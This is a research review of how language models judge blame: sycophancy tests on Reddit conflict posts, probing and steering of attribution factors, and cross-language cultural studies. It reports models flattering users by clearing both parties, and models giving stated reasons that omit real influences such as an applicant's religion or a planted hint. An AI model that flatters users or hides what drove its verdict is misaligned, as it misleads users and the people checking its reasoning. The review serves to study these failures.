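In all these studies a third party describes what happened, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe it themselves, and often want to know whether they were in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such requests using posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

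The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as the other party might have told it. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models judged the writer not at fault in both versions for 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

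The researchers regard this as a form of sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. They found a possible source in the datasets of paired answers, with the better one marked, that developers use as part of training. In several of these datasets, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedging.

Newer models still side with both parties. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 pairs through both developer interfaces and public apps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the developer interface and 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface, so a single figure for "DeepSeek" or "ChatGPT" would be misleading.

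The one-word format is also artificial. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, gave four models simulated requests for a verdict on everyday conflicts and let them answer freely. None refused, but three of the four usually commented on the situation without saying who was wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the ELEPHANT group, studies the effect on users. It first examines 2,000 posts whose writers the forum's readers had blamed, and reports that models cleared the writer in 51% of them. This figure needs care because the posts were chosen for the crowd's harsh verdicts, so any disagreement with the crowd could only make a judge look more lenient.

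Their two experiments, with 1,604 participants, are stronger evidence of harm. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to affirm the user or not to. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. It mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so users heard less about that person's circumstances.

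### Flattery or a one-sided account

Siding with the narrator looks a little like the actor-observer asymmetry. A person who explains his own act by the pressure he was under will probably mention that pressure when he tells the story, and a model that accepts the story will excuse him. When the other party tells it, she emphasizes the pressures on her and leaves out his. But the model is an observer in both cases, and only the account it reads and the person it is answering change.

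Flattery would produce the same verdicts even if the model explained everyone's behaviour in the same way. If training has made a model favour whoever is asking, it will clear both parties even when it would blame one of them if someone uninvolved asked. The model could also be lenient to everybody. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both parties in 49% of pairs, which is almost exactly the average in ELEPHANT.

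One of the benchmark's experiments helps separate these explanations. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the parties. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, compared with 67%. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, these figures should have fallen much more. Emotional validation of both sides did fall sharply, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o. So the warm tone seems to depend on who is asking, but the models probably cleared both sides mostly because each account was one-sided or because they are lenient in general.

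Warmth can also be appropriate when the verdict is sound. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation of sycophancy, criticises ELEPHANT's scores for single replies because they treat warmth as a sign of sycophancy, but accepts that the paired stories test more directly whether a model sides with the user.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If GPT-4o left out the worst thing a narrator did, clearing that narrator may be the right answer. When Wang used only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

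The forum's readers had voted only on the original posts. ELEPHANT assumes that people would take one side of each conflict, which is reasonable if they have read both accounts. But the models saw one account at a time, and people who read only the wrongdoer's version might often find him not at fault too. Without verdicts from such readers, the 48% figure isn't evidence that models side with narrators more than people do.

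A better test would keep the facts fixed and change only who asks. The warehouse worker, his injured colleague and a safety officer with no stake in the answer could each describe the same threat, false entry and broken leg, and ask whether the worker was wrong. If the model excused the worker only when he was asking, flattery would be the likely explanation, whereas excusing him whoever asked would mean the model was lenient about that case.

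### Why the direction varies

Models are more charitable than people in some of these designs and harsher in others, so the results don't show a general tendency to over-blame or over-excuse. Part of the difference may depend on whether a simple rule covers the case, such as that reporting fraud is right, equal shares are fair, or patients deserve equal treatment. Several models gave answers close to what such a rule would imply and showed less ambivalence than people did. This could make them generous to a whistleblower, severe towards a player who keeps one extra point, and unwilling to deny a smoker a kidney.

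Results also depend on whether the question is about responsibility or consequences. Models agreed with people that Patient B was responsible but disagreed about what should follow. The same concern for equality could lead a model to oppose a penalty in the kidney case, where it would have meant treating two patients unequally, and to support one in the points game, where it fell on someone for treating another player unequally.

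Models also seem to respond strongly to an excuse stated in the text, such as a patient's lack of information. The points game offered no excuse. The box task prompt did, by stating how hard each contestant had tried, but most models still gave more weight to force, so a stated excuse is apparently not always enough, at least for those older models.

These explanations remain guesses, because the studies used different models as well as different cases. GPT-3.5 was tested in the box task and the points game, where models looked harsh, but not in the whistleblowing study. To find out which feature matters, researchers would have to have one set of models and one group of people judge the same wrongdoing, varying the excuse, the penalty and the narrator one at a time.

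## Blame inside the model and in its stated reasons

A model's verdict on a person doesn't show which facts produced it, so Yu and colleagues looked for those facts inside the models. They assembled 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, compared the answers of 32 models with those of two psychologists, and then examined the internal activity of five small models.

### The general, the platoon leader and the soldier

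In one of their cases, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows. The strike injures the workers. The model must rate each man's responsibility and the blame he deserves as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

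The researchers took five considerations from the theories of Weiner, Shaver and Malle. On a plausible reading, they apply to the three men like this:

| Consideration | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: did he mean to do what he did? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness: was he free of orders and pressure? | Yes | Partly, since he had to strike but could choose B | No |
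| Foreknowledge: did he know the likely result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability: could he have prevented it? | Only by checking first | Yes, by choosing B | Perhaps, by speaking up |
| Obligation: was it his duty to prevent it? | Yes, as commander | Yes | Less clearly |

Intention here means only that a man meant to do the act, so he can have it without wanting anyone hurt. The platoon leader deserves the most blame, because a strike on B would have satisfied the general's order. The general's ignorance excuses him unless he should have asked who was inside. The soldier is the hardest to judge, because he knew as much as the platoon leader but was under orders. A judge who overlooks the order would blame both men equally, while one who thinks an order is always a full excuse wouldn't blame the soldier at all.

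About five-eighths of the questions come from short cases like this one, which the researchers adapted from attribution research. Other cases involve a crash during a driving test, an allergic reaction in a restaurant, and a gunman acting on orders. The remaining 2,863 questions concern disputes from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, which language models rewrote as brief third-person stories. Every case has a Chinese and an English version.

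Two social psychologists independently labelled all 8,800 original questions and chose the same label for 86.8% of them. The researchers discarded the rest. Each remaining question has a single reference answer, but the filtering also removed many cases on which reasonable people disagree, and the reference answers are still the shared opinion of two people.

### Agreement with the psychologists

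Grok-4.3 did best, matching the psychologists' exact label 58% of the time across responsibility and blame. Its rank correlation was 0.627, where 1 means that a model and the psychologists put the people within a case in the same order. A model can get every label wrong and still have a rank correlation of 1. This would happen if the psychologists rated the platoon leader "high", the soldier "medium" and the general "low", and the model rated them "medium", "low" and "no".

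Always choosing the most common label would match the psychologists on about 41% of the responsibility questions, so 58% is a modest score. But the labels are hard to predict even when the relevant facts are known. Yu and colleagues wrote a simple rule based on attribution theory and gave it the correct values for all five considerations. It matched the psychologists on only 47% of the blame questions and 34% of the responsibility questions. Some of the models' errors are therefore probably disagreements about the boundary between "medium" and "high".

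The models did worse in cases like the artillery strike than their overall scores suggest. When ranking people by responsibility, Grok-4.3 had a correlation of 0.67 in cases without a chain of command or supervision, but only 0.32 in cases where one person gave another orders. The figure fell by more than half for all nine models that the researchers reached through companies' own interfaces. The psychologists' agreement with each other about responsibility also fell in these cases, but by much less.

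Orders are a classic situational pressure, so it would be useful to know whether the models blamed subordinates too much or too little. Yu and colleagues report only agreement, which doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model that was always one step too harsh would have the same rate of exact agreement as one that was always one step too lenient.

Among the 23 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, larger ones agreed more with the psychologists. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of size accounts for 77% of the variation in exact agreement and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. On responsibility, for example, exact agreement was 14% for a Llama model with one billion parameters, 38% for one with eight billion and 52% for one with 70 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since three successive generations of Qwen models with seven or eight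 billion parameters scored 38%, 42% and 48%.

The researchers also tried four prompts. The table averages the results over all 32 models and both kinds of question.

| Prompt | Exact agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.5% | 0.373 |
| Reason step by step | 43.1% | 0.397 |
| Answer, then review the answer | 40.3% | 0.337 |
| Analyse the five considerations first | 41.9% | 0.387 |

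Listing the five considerations helped slightly less than asking for step-by-step reasoning, so forgetting to consider coercion or knowledge was probably not the models' main problem. Asking them to review their answers made their rankings worse.

### Reading and pushing the internal activity

As a model processes a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. The five models that the researchers examined have between 16 and 36 layers. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from those numbers. For foreknowledge, it computes

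P(he knew) = σ(w·z + b)

where z is the list of numbers at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to cases in which they already knew whether the person had foreseen the harm. They then tested the probe on a type of story it had not been fitted to, such as military strikes after driving tests and food allergies. Guessing would score 50%.

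A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore changed the activity just before the model gave its verdict:

new z = z ± αv

Here α is the size of the push, and v is the direction in which the probe's evidence for foreknowledge increases, after removing what it shares with the probes for the other considerations. If the model was about to rate the soldier's blame "medium", a push towards "he knew" should raise the rating and a push the other way should lower it. The researchers counted a success only if both pushes worked. When the rating was already at the top or bottom of the scale, only the one possible push had to work. A consideration passed if its pushes succeeded on reliably more than half of the questions and outperformed pushes of the same size both in a random direction and in a direction learned from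 scrambled labels.

| Consideration | How well probes read it | Whether pushes moved verdicts as theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Best, near 90% in the three larger models | In all five models, for both responsibility and blame |
| Obligation | Best, near 90% in the three larger models | In all five models, for both responsibility and blame |
| Foreknowledge | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | For both in the Llama models, for responsibility only in the Qwen models |
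| Voluntariness | Varied between models | In all five models, but only at some layers |
| Controllability | Varied between models | Least often, at isolated layers |

Pushes worked best about 60% of the way through the layers, where 33 of the 50 combinations of model, question and consideration passed. All 20 combinations involving intention or obligation passed, compared with 13 of the 30 involving the other three considerations.

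### Whether this amounts to dispositional bias

Voluntariness and controllability contain much of the information about a person's situation. If a model reliably detects that the soldier meant to fire but only sometimes factors in the order, it will tend to blame him too much. This would resemble the incomplete correction for the situation that Gilbert and colleagues described in people.

The results don't establish such a bias, partly because neither intention nor obligation is a character trait. A man can intend to shoot without being cruel, and his duty to protect others comes from his role, which is part of his circumstances. A model that relied entirely on intention and obligation would neglect excuses, but it wouldn't necessarily attribute misconduct to bad character.

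The data are also uneven. Every template for the invented cases ties voluntariness to a person's role, so no soldier under orders appears in a second version that differs only in having no orders. A probe could therefore learn to recognise subordinates instead of pressure. The templates tie obligation to role in the same way, and probes may detect it well partly because supervisors are easy to recognise. Only 54% of the questions have a label for voluntariness, while all of them have one for intention.

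The test for pushes also favours considerations that matter in most cases. In Malle's path model, controllability (the ability to prevent harm) matters mainly when the harm was unintended. A fair judge could therefore give controllability great weight in some cases and none in others, and still fail a test that requires an effect on more than half of cases. Yu and colleagues warn that failing the test doesn't prove that a model ignores a consideration.

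The five models have between one and eight billion parameters. Among the open models, agreement with the psychologists rose with size, so larger models may handle orders and practical constraints better.

### Reading intent from harm

Intention reliably changes verdicts, so it matters whether models judge it correctly. People tend to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person who caused it knew about it and didn't care about it in either case. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for it in models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

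The models read 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones, and rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the person had caused the effect. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harm.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

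In an earlier experiment with 22 people and 20 of the scenarios, the gap was 3.15. The effect was therefore about twice as strong in the larger Gemma model as in people, and about half as strong in Mistral and Llama. The gaps before fine-tuning may be small because a raw text predictor is bad at answering such questions, rather than because it is impartial.

Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the internal activity at one layer of the fine-tuned models with that of the original model. At the layer where this worked best, the gap disappeared or nearly did in Llama, Mistral and the smaller Gemma. They conclude that the effect is localised in a few middle-to-late layers. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the activity at any layer carries the results of all the earlier ones, so replacing it removes everything fine-tuning had changed up to that point.

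In the warehouse case, a model with this tendency might conclude from the seriousness of the injury that the worker meant his colleague to get hurt.

### Whether written reasons show what drove a verdict

People who receive a verdict from a model can rarely inspect its internal activity. At best they get a written explanation, which can be wrong about the person, the model, or both. Wang points out that an explanation could accurately describe how a model predicted someone's decision and still misdescribe how the person made it. The worker can dispute what a model writes about his motives, because he was there, but he can't observe what drove the model's verdict.

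The probes could detect the five considerations in a model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Their average accuracy was 73.8% at that point and 71.1% just before the model gave its verdict. The information was therefore present before the written analysis, although the model may still have used the analysis to weigh it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research from the same year in which models often kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

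Explanations can also leave out something that influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and checked whether models mentioned using it. Models trained to reason before answering mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in more ordinary decisions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications with the same finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved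 applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

A model's explanation can also cite something that did not affect its judgment. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), models judged actions described in text and accompanied by an image. Removing the image often left the moral rating unchanged, even when the explanation had appeared to rely on the image.

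Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, they argue, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked other models to make such predictions with and without the explanation, and measured

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

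For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come only from reading a sensible-sounding argument.

These gains are useful, but most of the errors remained, and between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car hit the men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Six of the seven datasets concerned matters such as heart disease and income, so the average gains are weak evidence about explanations of wrongdoing.

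Both sets of findings can be correct, because an explanation can improve predictions while omitting a small influence such as religion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that the tests measure different things, even though they are all called tests of faithfulness.

People can agree with a model's verdict without accepting its reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of 500 moral questions. For excuses, they also asked people and models why each one did or didn't hold. Two people gave the same reason 63% of the time, and a person and a model did so 54% of the time. The difference is fairly small, and people disagree with each other about reasons too. Machidon and colleagues treat the models' reasons only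 as stated grounds, not as evidence of what caused the verdicts.

### Contesting a judgement

Suppose a model advises the firm to dismiss the warehouse worker and explains that his file contains no evidence of a threat. The worker would naturally check the file and supply any missing message from the manager.

A model's stated reasons are worth checking. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models answer factual questions by choosing between short profiles, mostly of films or people, and describe what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile.

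Supplying a missing fact has less certain results. When Rastogi added a sentence to a profile with the kind of fact the model had asked for, three models switched to that profile more often than when the added sentence was irrelevant. The same comparison was inconclusive for three other models, and for the original three when they had six profiles to choose from. With six profiles, an irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. So if the worker's message reversed the verdict, this alone wouldn't prove that the lack of evidence had been the real reason.

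How he presents his case may also matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum. Minor edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what the models' own inconsistency would produce, but retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%. Adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" made models blame the narrator more, which is reasonable because repeated behaviour is one of Kelley's cues. But a line in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong often had the same effect, although it added no facts about the dispute.

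The format of the prompt also affected the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured prompts that differed in, for example, whether the model gave its verdict or its explanation first. Any two of these prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Their sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the unstable "no one at fault", so agreement may be higher for ordinary disputes. Still, a model might rule against a worker under one prompt and for the same worker under another, with an equally fluent explanation each time.

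If the stated reason is false, the verdict should be reconsidered, whatever actually led the model to it. If the reason is true, something unstated may still have influenced the model. The firm could investigate by running the case several times as it stands, then with the manager's message added, and then with an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. It could also change only the worker's name or religion. The worker usually can't run these tests himself. To detect an influence as small as the 3.7 points in the loan decisions, the firm would have to test many cases.

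## Comparisons across cultures and languages

The language of a case file may also affect how a model judges the person described in it. Psychologists once believed, mainly from studies of Western participants, that people everywhere tend to explain behaviour by character. Later research, recounted in *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity*, found East Asian participants more likely to cite circumstances. Language models learn from text written in many countries, so they may have learned more than one habit of explanation and might switch between them depending on the language of the prompt.

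### Children and adults in two countries

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. According to Lumen Learning's social psychology textbook, American and Indian children aged 8 and 11 explained bad behaviour in similar ways. The explanations of 15-year-olds and adults differed, with Americans giving more weight to character and Indians giving more weight to circumstances.

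If this tendency were simply part of how human perception develops, it would grow at about the same rate in both countries. Miller's results suggest that children learn from the adults around them which causes are worth mentioning. The results don't show which country's adults explained the behaviour better.

Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* gives the formula behind the comparison:

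share for character = character explanations ÷ (character explanations + situational explanations)

Someone who mentions four traits and two circumstances scores 67%, while someone who mentions four traits and four circumstances scores 50%, despite saying just as much about character. The lower Indian scores could therefore mean that Indian adults said less about character, or only that they said more about circumstances.

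### Two murders in the newspapers

Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and cause*, looked for a similar difference in reports of two mass murders in the United States. In one, a Chinese physics student shot his adviser and several other people after losing a nomination for an academic prize. In the other, an American postal worker who had lost his job shot his supervisor. Reporters for English-language newspapers wrote more about the killers' psychological problems, while reporters for Chinese-language newspapers, also published in the United States, wrote more about strained relationships.

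Morris and Peng then turned the newspapers' explanations into a list of 9 causes in the killer's character and 19 in his circumstances, and asked physics graduate students to rate the importance of each. The American students gave more weight to character and less to circumstances than the Chinese students did. The Americans also leaned further towards character for the Chinese killer than for the American one, as the ultimate attribution error predicts, while the Chinese students treated the two killers alike. The two groups disagreed about whether different circumstances might have averted the murders.

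Murder is an odd case for studying dispositional bias, because hardly anyone commits it under any circumstances. Many students lose prizes and many workers lose jobs without shooting anybody, so by Kelley's consensus cue it is reasonable to think these two men were unusual. The Americans' answers may not have been biased. But the Chinese students weren't necessarily wrong either, since an unusual man might never have killed anyone if he had kept his job.

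### A failed replication in Taiwan

Lien (連), Chu (朱) and colleagues (2006), in *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (roughly, "Do Chinese people lack the fundamental and ultimate attribution errors?"), doubted that culture explained these results. Morris and Peng's Chinese respondents were foreign students in the United States, who might have noticed the pressures on the killers because they were under pressure themselves. The two stories also differed in more than the killer's nationality. The postal worker's workplace seemed to be a factor, since his colleagues disliked their managers too and his was not the only such killing by a postal worker at the time.

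The researchers therefore wrote each story in two versions, one with a Taiwanese killer and one with an American. Each of 88 students at National Taiwan University read one of the four versions and rated 28 possible causes from 1 (not a cause) to 7 (the most important cause).

| Killer | Average rating of character causes | Average rating of circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
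| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
| Taiwanese postal worker | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American postal worker | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Morris and Peng could compare only a Chinese student with an American postal worker. The Taiwanese data cover all four combinations of story and nationality, and the character ratings depended mostly on the story. Comparing only the Taiwanese student with the American postal worker would suggest that respondents judged their own countryman's character more harshly (4.71 to 3.52), while comparing the American student with the Taiwanese postal worker would suggest that they judged the foreigner's more harshly. Nationality had a smaller effect, and only on circumstances, to which respondents gave more weight when the killer was Taiwanese.

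Overall, these students rated character above circumstances, unlike the Chinese students in the original survey. The study failed to replicate the original finding, but it doesn't show that Taiwanese and American students explain murder in the same way, because no Americans took part.

The comparison between the two averages also depends on which causes the researchers listed. Adding several unlikely circumstances would lower the average for circumstances without changing anyone's view of the killer. Half of the students sorted the causes themselves, and more than 70% of them classed as character three causes that the researchers had counted as circumstances.

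A second study by Lien and colleagues illustrates the problem with the list and shows that people in Taiwan make different allowances for different groups. After the 2000 presidential election, 24 supporters of the losing candidate James Soong and 20 students who did not support him rated the causes of his defeat from 0 to 100. Non-supporters rated his personal qualities at 69 and his circumstances at 40, while supporters rated them at 58 and 50. The two groups hardly differed in their ratings for another defeated candidate, whom neither supported. When the researchers left out circumstances that mainly concerned this other candidate, the supporters' average for Soong's circumstances rose to 57, almost equal to their 58 for his personal qualities.

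### Circumstances that make an act more revealing

Lien and colleagues also argue that paying attention to circumstances does not always favour the accused, because some circumstances discourage the act. For example, killing a teacher violates a strong social norm, especially in a Confucian culture, so an observer who is highly aware of that norm may conclude that only a very unusual person would do it.

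Bayes' rule supports this argument. In the earlier warehouse figures, with no pressure in either direction, 57% of the workers who falsified a log were dishonest. Suppose the firm now checks every log and dismisses anyone who falsifies one, so that only 40% of the 100 dishonest workers and 1% of the 900 honest ones still do it. That makes 40 dishonest falsifiers and 9 honest ones, so the probability that a falsifier is dishonest rises to 82%.

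A judge who takes full account of the situation will sometimes blame character more than a judge who ignores the situation. A researcher who counts every answer that blames character as a failure to notice circumstances would then score the better judge as more biased.

Research on newspapers has had mixed results too. *News reporting in the West and the East* used content analysis to compare the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*. It found a cultural difference in dispositional explanations for crimes by adults, but none in the coverage of youth crime or media scandals. The 1994 result may therefore hold for only some kinds of wrongdoing.

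### Attention to circumstances

East Asians also make the mistake that American readers made with the assigned Castro essays, which suggests that they too think in terms of character. In a 1999 study by Douglas Krull and colleagues, summarised by Lien and colleagues, students in Taiwan and Hong Kong inferred attitudes and abilities from behaviour about as readily as Americans did. How strongly a respondent held collectivist values made no difference.

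Cultural differences appear when something draws attention to the constraint on a person's behavior. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett told Koreans and Americans that an essay writer had been assigned a side, and both groups still inferred the writer's attitude from the essay. When participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves using the same arguments, the Koreans made a weaker inference than the Americans. Jones and Harris had also asked American students to write an assigned essay first, in a similar 1967 experiment, and it hardly weakened their inferences. Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama found a similar difference between Japanese and American readers when the essay was short and unconvincing, but not when it was long and persuasive.

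*Causal Attribution Across Cultures* (Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan, 1999) reviewed this literature and concluded that people in many cultures explain behaviour by character. It argues that East Asians differ mainly in believing more strongly that context matters, which helps them avoid correspondence bias as long as the situational constraint is conspicuous. Miller's scores would fit this account if the Indian adults had added circumstances to their explanations without removing character.

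The review also reports that East Asians see character as easier to change, which makes it a less stable cause in Weiner's terms. Two managers could therefore agree that the warehouse worker signed because he was dishonest but disagree about whether he is likely to do it again.

In another study summarised by Lien and colleagues, Koreans and Americans estimated how many people would lend someone the bus fare. Compared with the Americans, the Koreans expected more people to lend it when those people had plenty of change, and fewer when they had only enough for themselves. The Koreans therefore thought the situation had a larger effect.

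### Cues to culture

People who know two cultures may switch between the two cultures' ways of explaining behavior. In an experiment described by Lumen Learning, Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris and colleagues showed Hong Kong students either American or Chinese symbols and then asked them why an overweight boy had eaten a cake. Students who had seen American symbols attributed his behavior less to the situation.

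Language might work as a cue in the same way. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (2026) cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English than in Chinese. But *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* reports that brief cues towards independence or interdependence did not change the psychological processes known to vary between cultures.

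These studies concern people who have lived with two cultures. A model learns only from text, but its Chinese and English training texts may explain wrongdoing differently, as the two sets of newspapers did.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang tested this idea in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They gave a series of psychological measures in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), each model answered each measure 100 times in each language.

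For the attribution measure, the models read 12 short written cases and rated how far personality and environment had caused each person's behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that both models attributed behaviour more to the situation in Chinese and more to character in English. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects in their study were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That description covers all the measures together, including some unrelated to explaining behaviour.

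The researchers then began some English prompts with "You are an average person born and living in China." This moved the English answers towards the Chinese ones. The result is consistent with language having acted as a cue to culture, since an explicit cue had much the same effect.

The 100 repetitions show how consistently a model answers these 12 cases, but 100 answers from one model are not like the answers of 100 people. Researchers would need more cases to learn whether the language effect holds for other kinds of behaviour, and more models to learn whether it holds for other models.

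### A disputed replication

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, used more models and test items than the earlier study. They tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, on 30 vignettes about everyday behaviour. The models rated four statements about each vignette from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across all eight models, ratings in Chinese averaged only 0.02 points higher than in English, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Sun and Wang concluded that the cultural tendencies in the earlier study were fragile and depended on the particular models and tasks used.

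That average combines effects in opposite directions. Ratings by Qwen, a Chinese model, were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's were each about 0.18 points lower. All three differences were statistically significant, and the three models include updated versions of both models in the original study. The other five models' ratings changed by no more than 0.03 points in either direction.

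These differences are hard to interpret. Some of the statements blamed character and others blamed circumstances, but the published statistics are consistent with an analysis that pooled all 120 ratings in each language. Suppose a model rates two statements about character at 6 and two about circumstances at 2 in English, and does the reverse in Chinese. Its average is 4 in both languages, even though its explanation has reversed. A model that simply agrees more with every statement in Chinese would show a difference without changing its explanation. Unless Sun and Wang reverse-scored one kind of statement, which the paper does not mention, neither the zero effects nor the significant ones show whether a model favored character or circumstances.

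Another problem is that Sun and Wang told the models to answer this task as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. In the original study, a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. If that finding is correct, using the instruction in both languages should remove most of the language effect, so Lu, Song and Zhang would have predicted a small difference.

Sun and Wang also ran a version of their prompts without the cultural role and report no significant difference between the two versions, which partly answers the objection. But if they compared the versions using the same pooled averages, they could have missed a shift between character and circumstances.

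Their sample instructions also told models not to make assumptions about unstated details, such as personality traits, and to answer 4 when a scenario gave too little information. These instructions discourage models from making the assumptions that a test of dispositional bias is supposed to detect, and they push ratings in both languages towards the middle of the scale.

Some of Sun and Wang's criticisms are still sound. Two models and 12 vignettes are a narrow basis for a claim about generative AI in general, and the original researchers did not release their test items, so nobody could repeat the test exactly. Sun and Wang also suspect that the models had memorised published questionnaires, but they note that only the attribution task used non-public material, so this concern matters less here. Their experiment neither confirms nor refutes the original result for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5.

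### A colleague who is always late

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5 on tasks involving both text and images. Kaiping Peng also co-authored the newspaper study. The attribution task used a single workplace case, in which a team has an important project and one member keeps turning up late. Each model rated ten possible causes of the lateness on a seven-point scale, 100 times in each language.

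ERNIE rated causes within the individual at an average of 4.84 in English and 4.66 in Chinese. GPT-4o's averages were 4.65 and 4.70, which do not reliably differ. Only ERNIE, the Chinese model, changed in the direction that Lu, Song and Zhang had reported, by just 0.18 points.

Even that change may have come from the wording. The English version calls the latecomer "Z", while the Chinese version calls him Xiao Li, a familiar form of address that Chinese colleagues use for a younger person. Readers of any culture may well be more forgiving of Xiao Li than of Z.

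The models also rated collective causes, with a combined average of 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English. Hu and colleagues treat this score as a measure of situational or collective attribution, but the task comes from research on blaming a group's disposition instead of an individual's, which is still a judgement of character, as in "That team is careless." In the warehouse case, a model that moved blame from the worker to the whole night shift would score higher on collective attribution without giving any more weight to the manager's threat.

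The earlier caution about standardised effects also applies here. ERNIE rated collective causes 0.36 points higher than GPT-4o did, averaged over the two languages. Dividing this difference by the spread of the answers gives 1.14 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect, but it is large mainly because each model gave nearly the same answer every time. The same may be true of the medium to large effects that Lu and Zhang described, since Sun and Wang list the temperature setting in Lu and Zhang's study as 0, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

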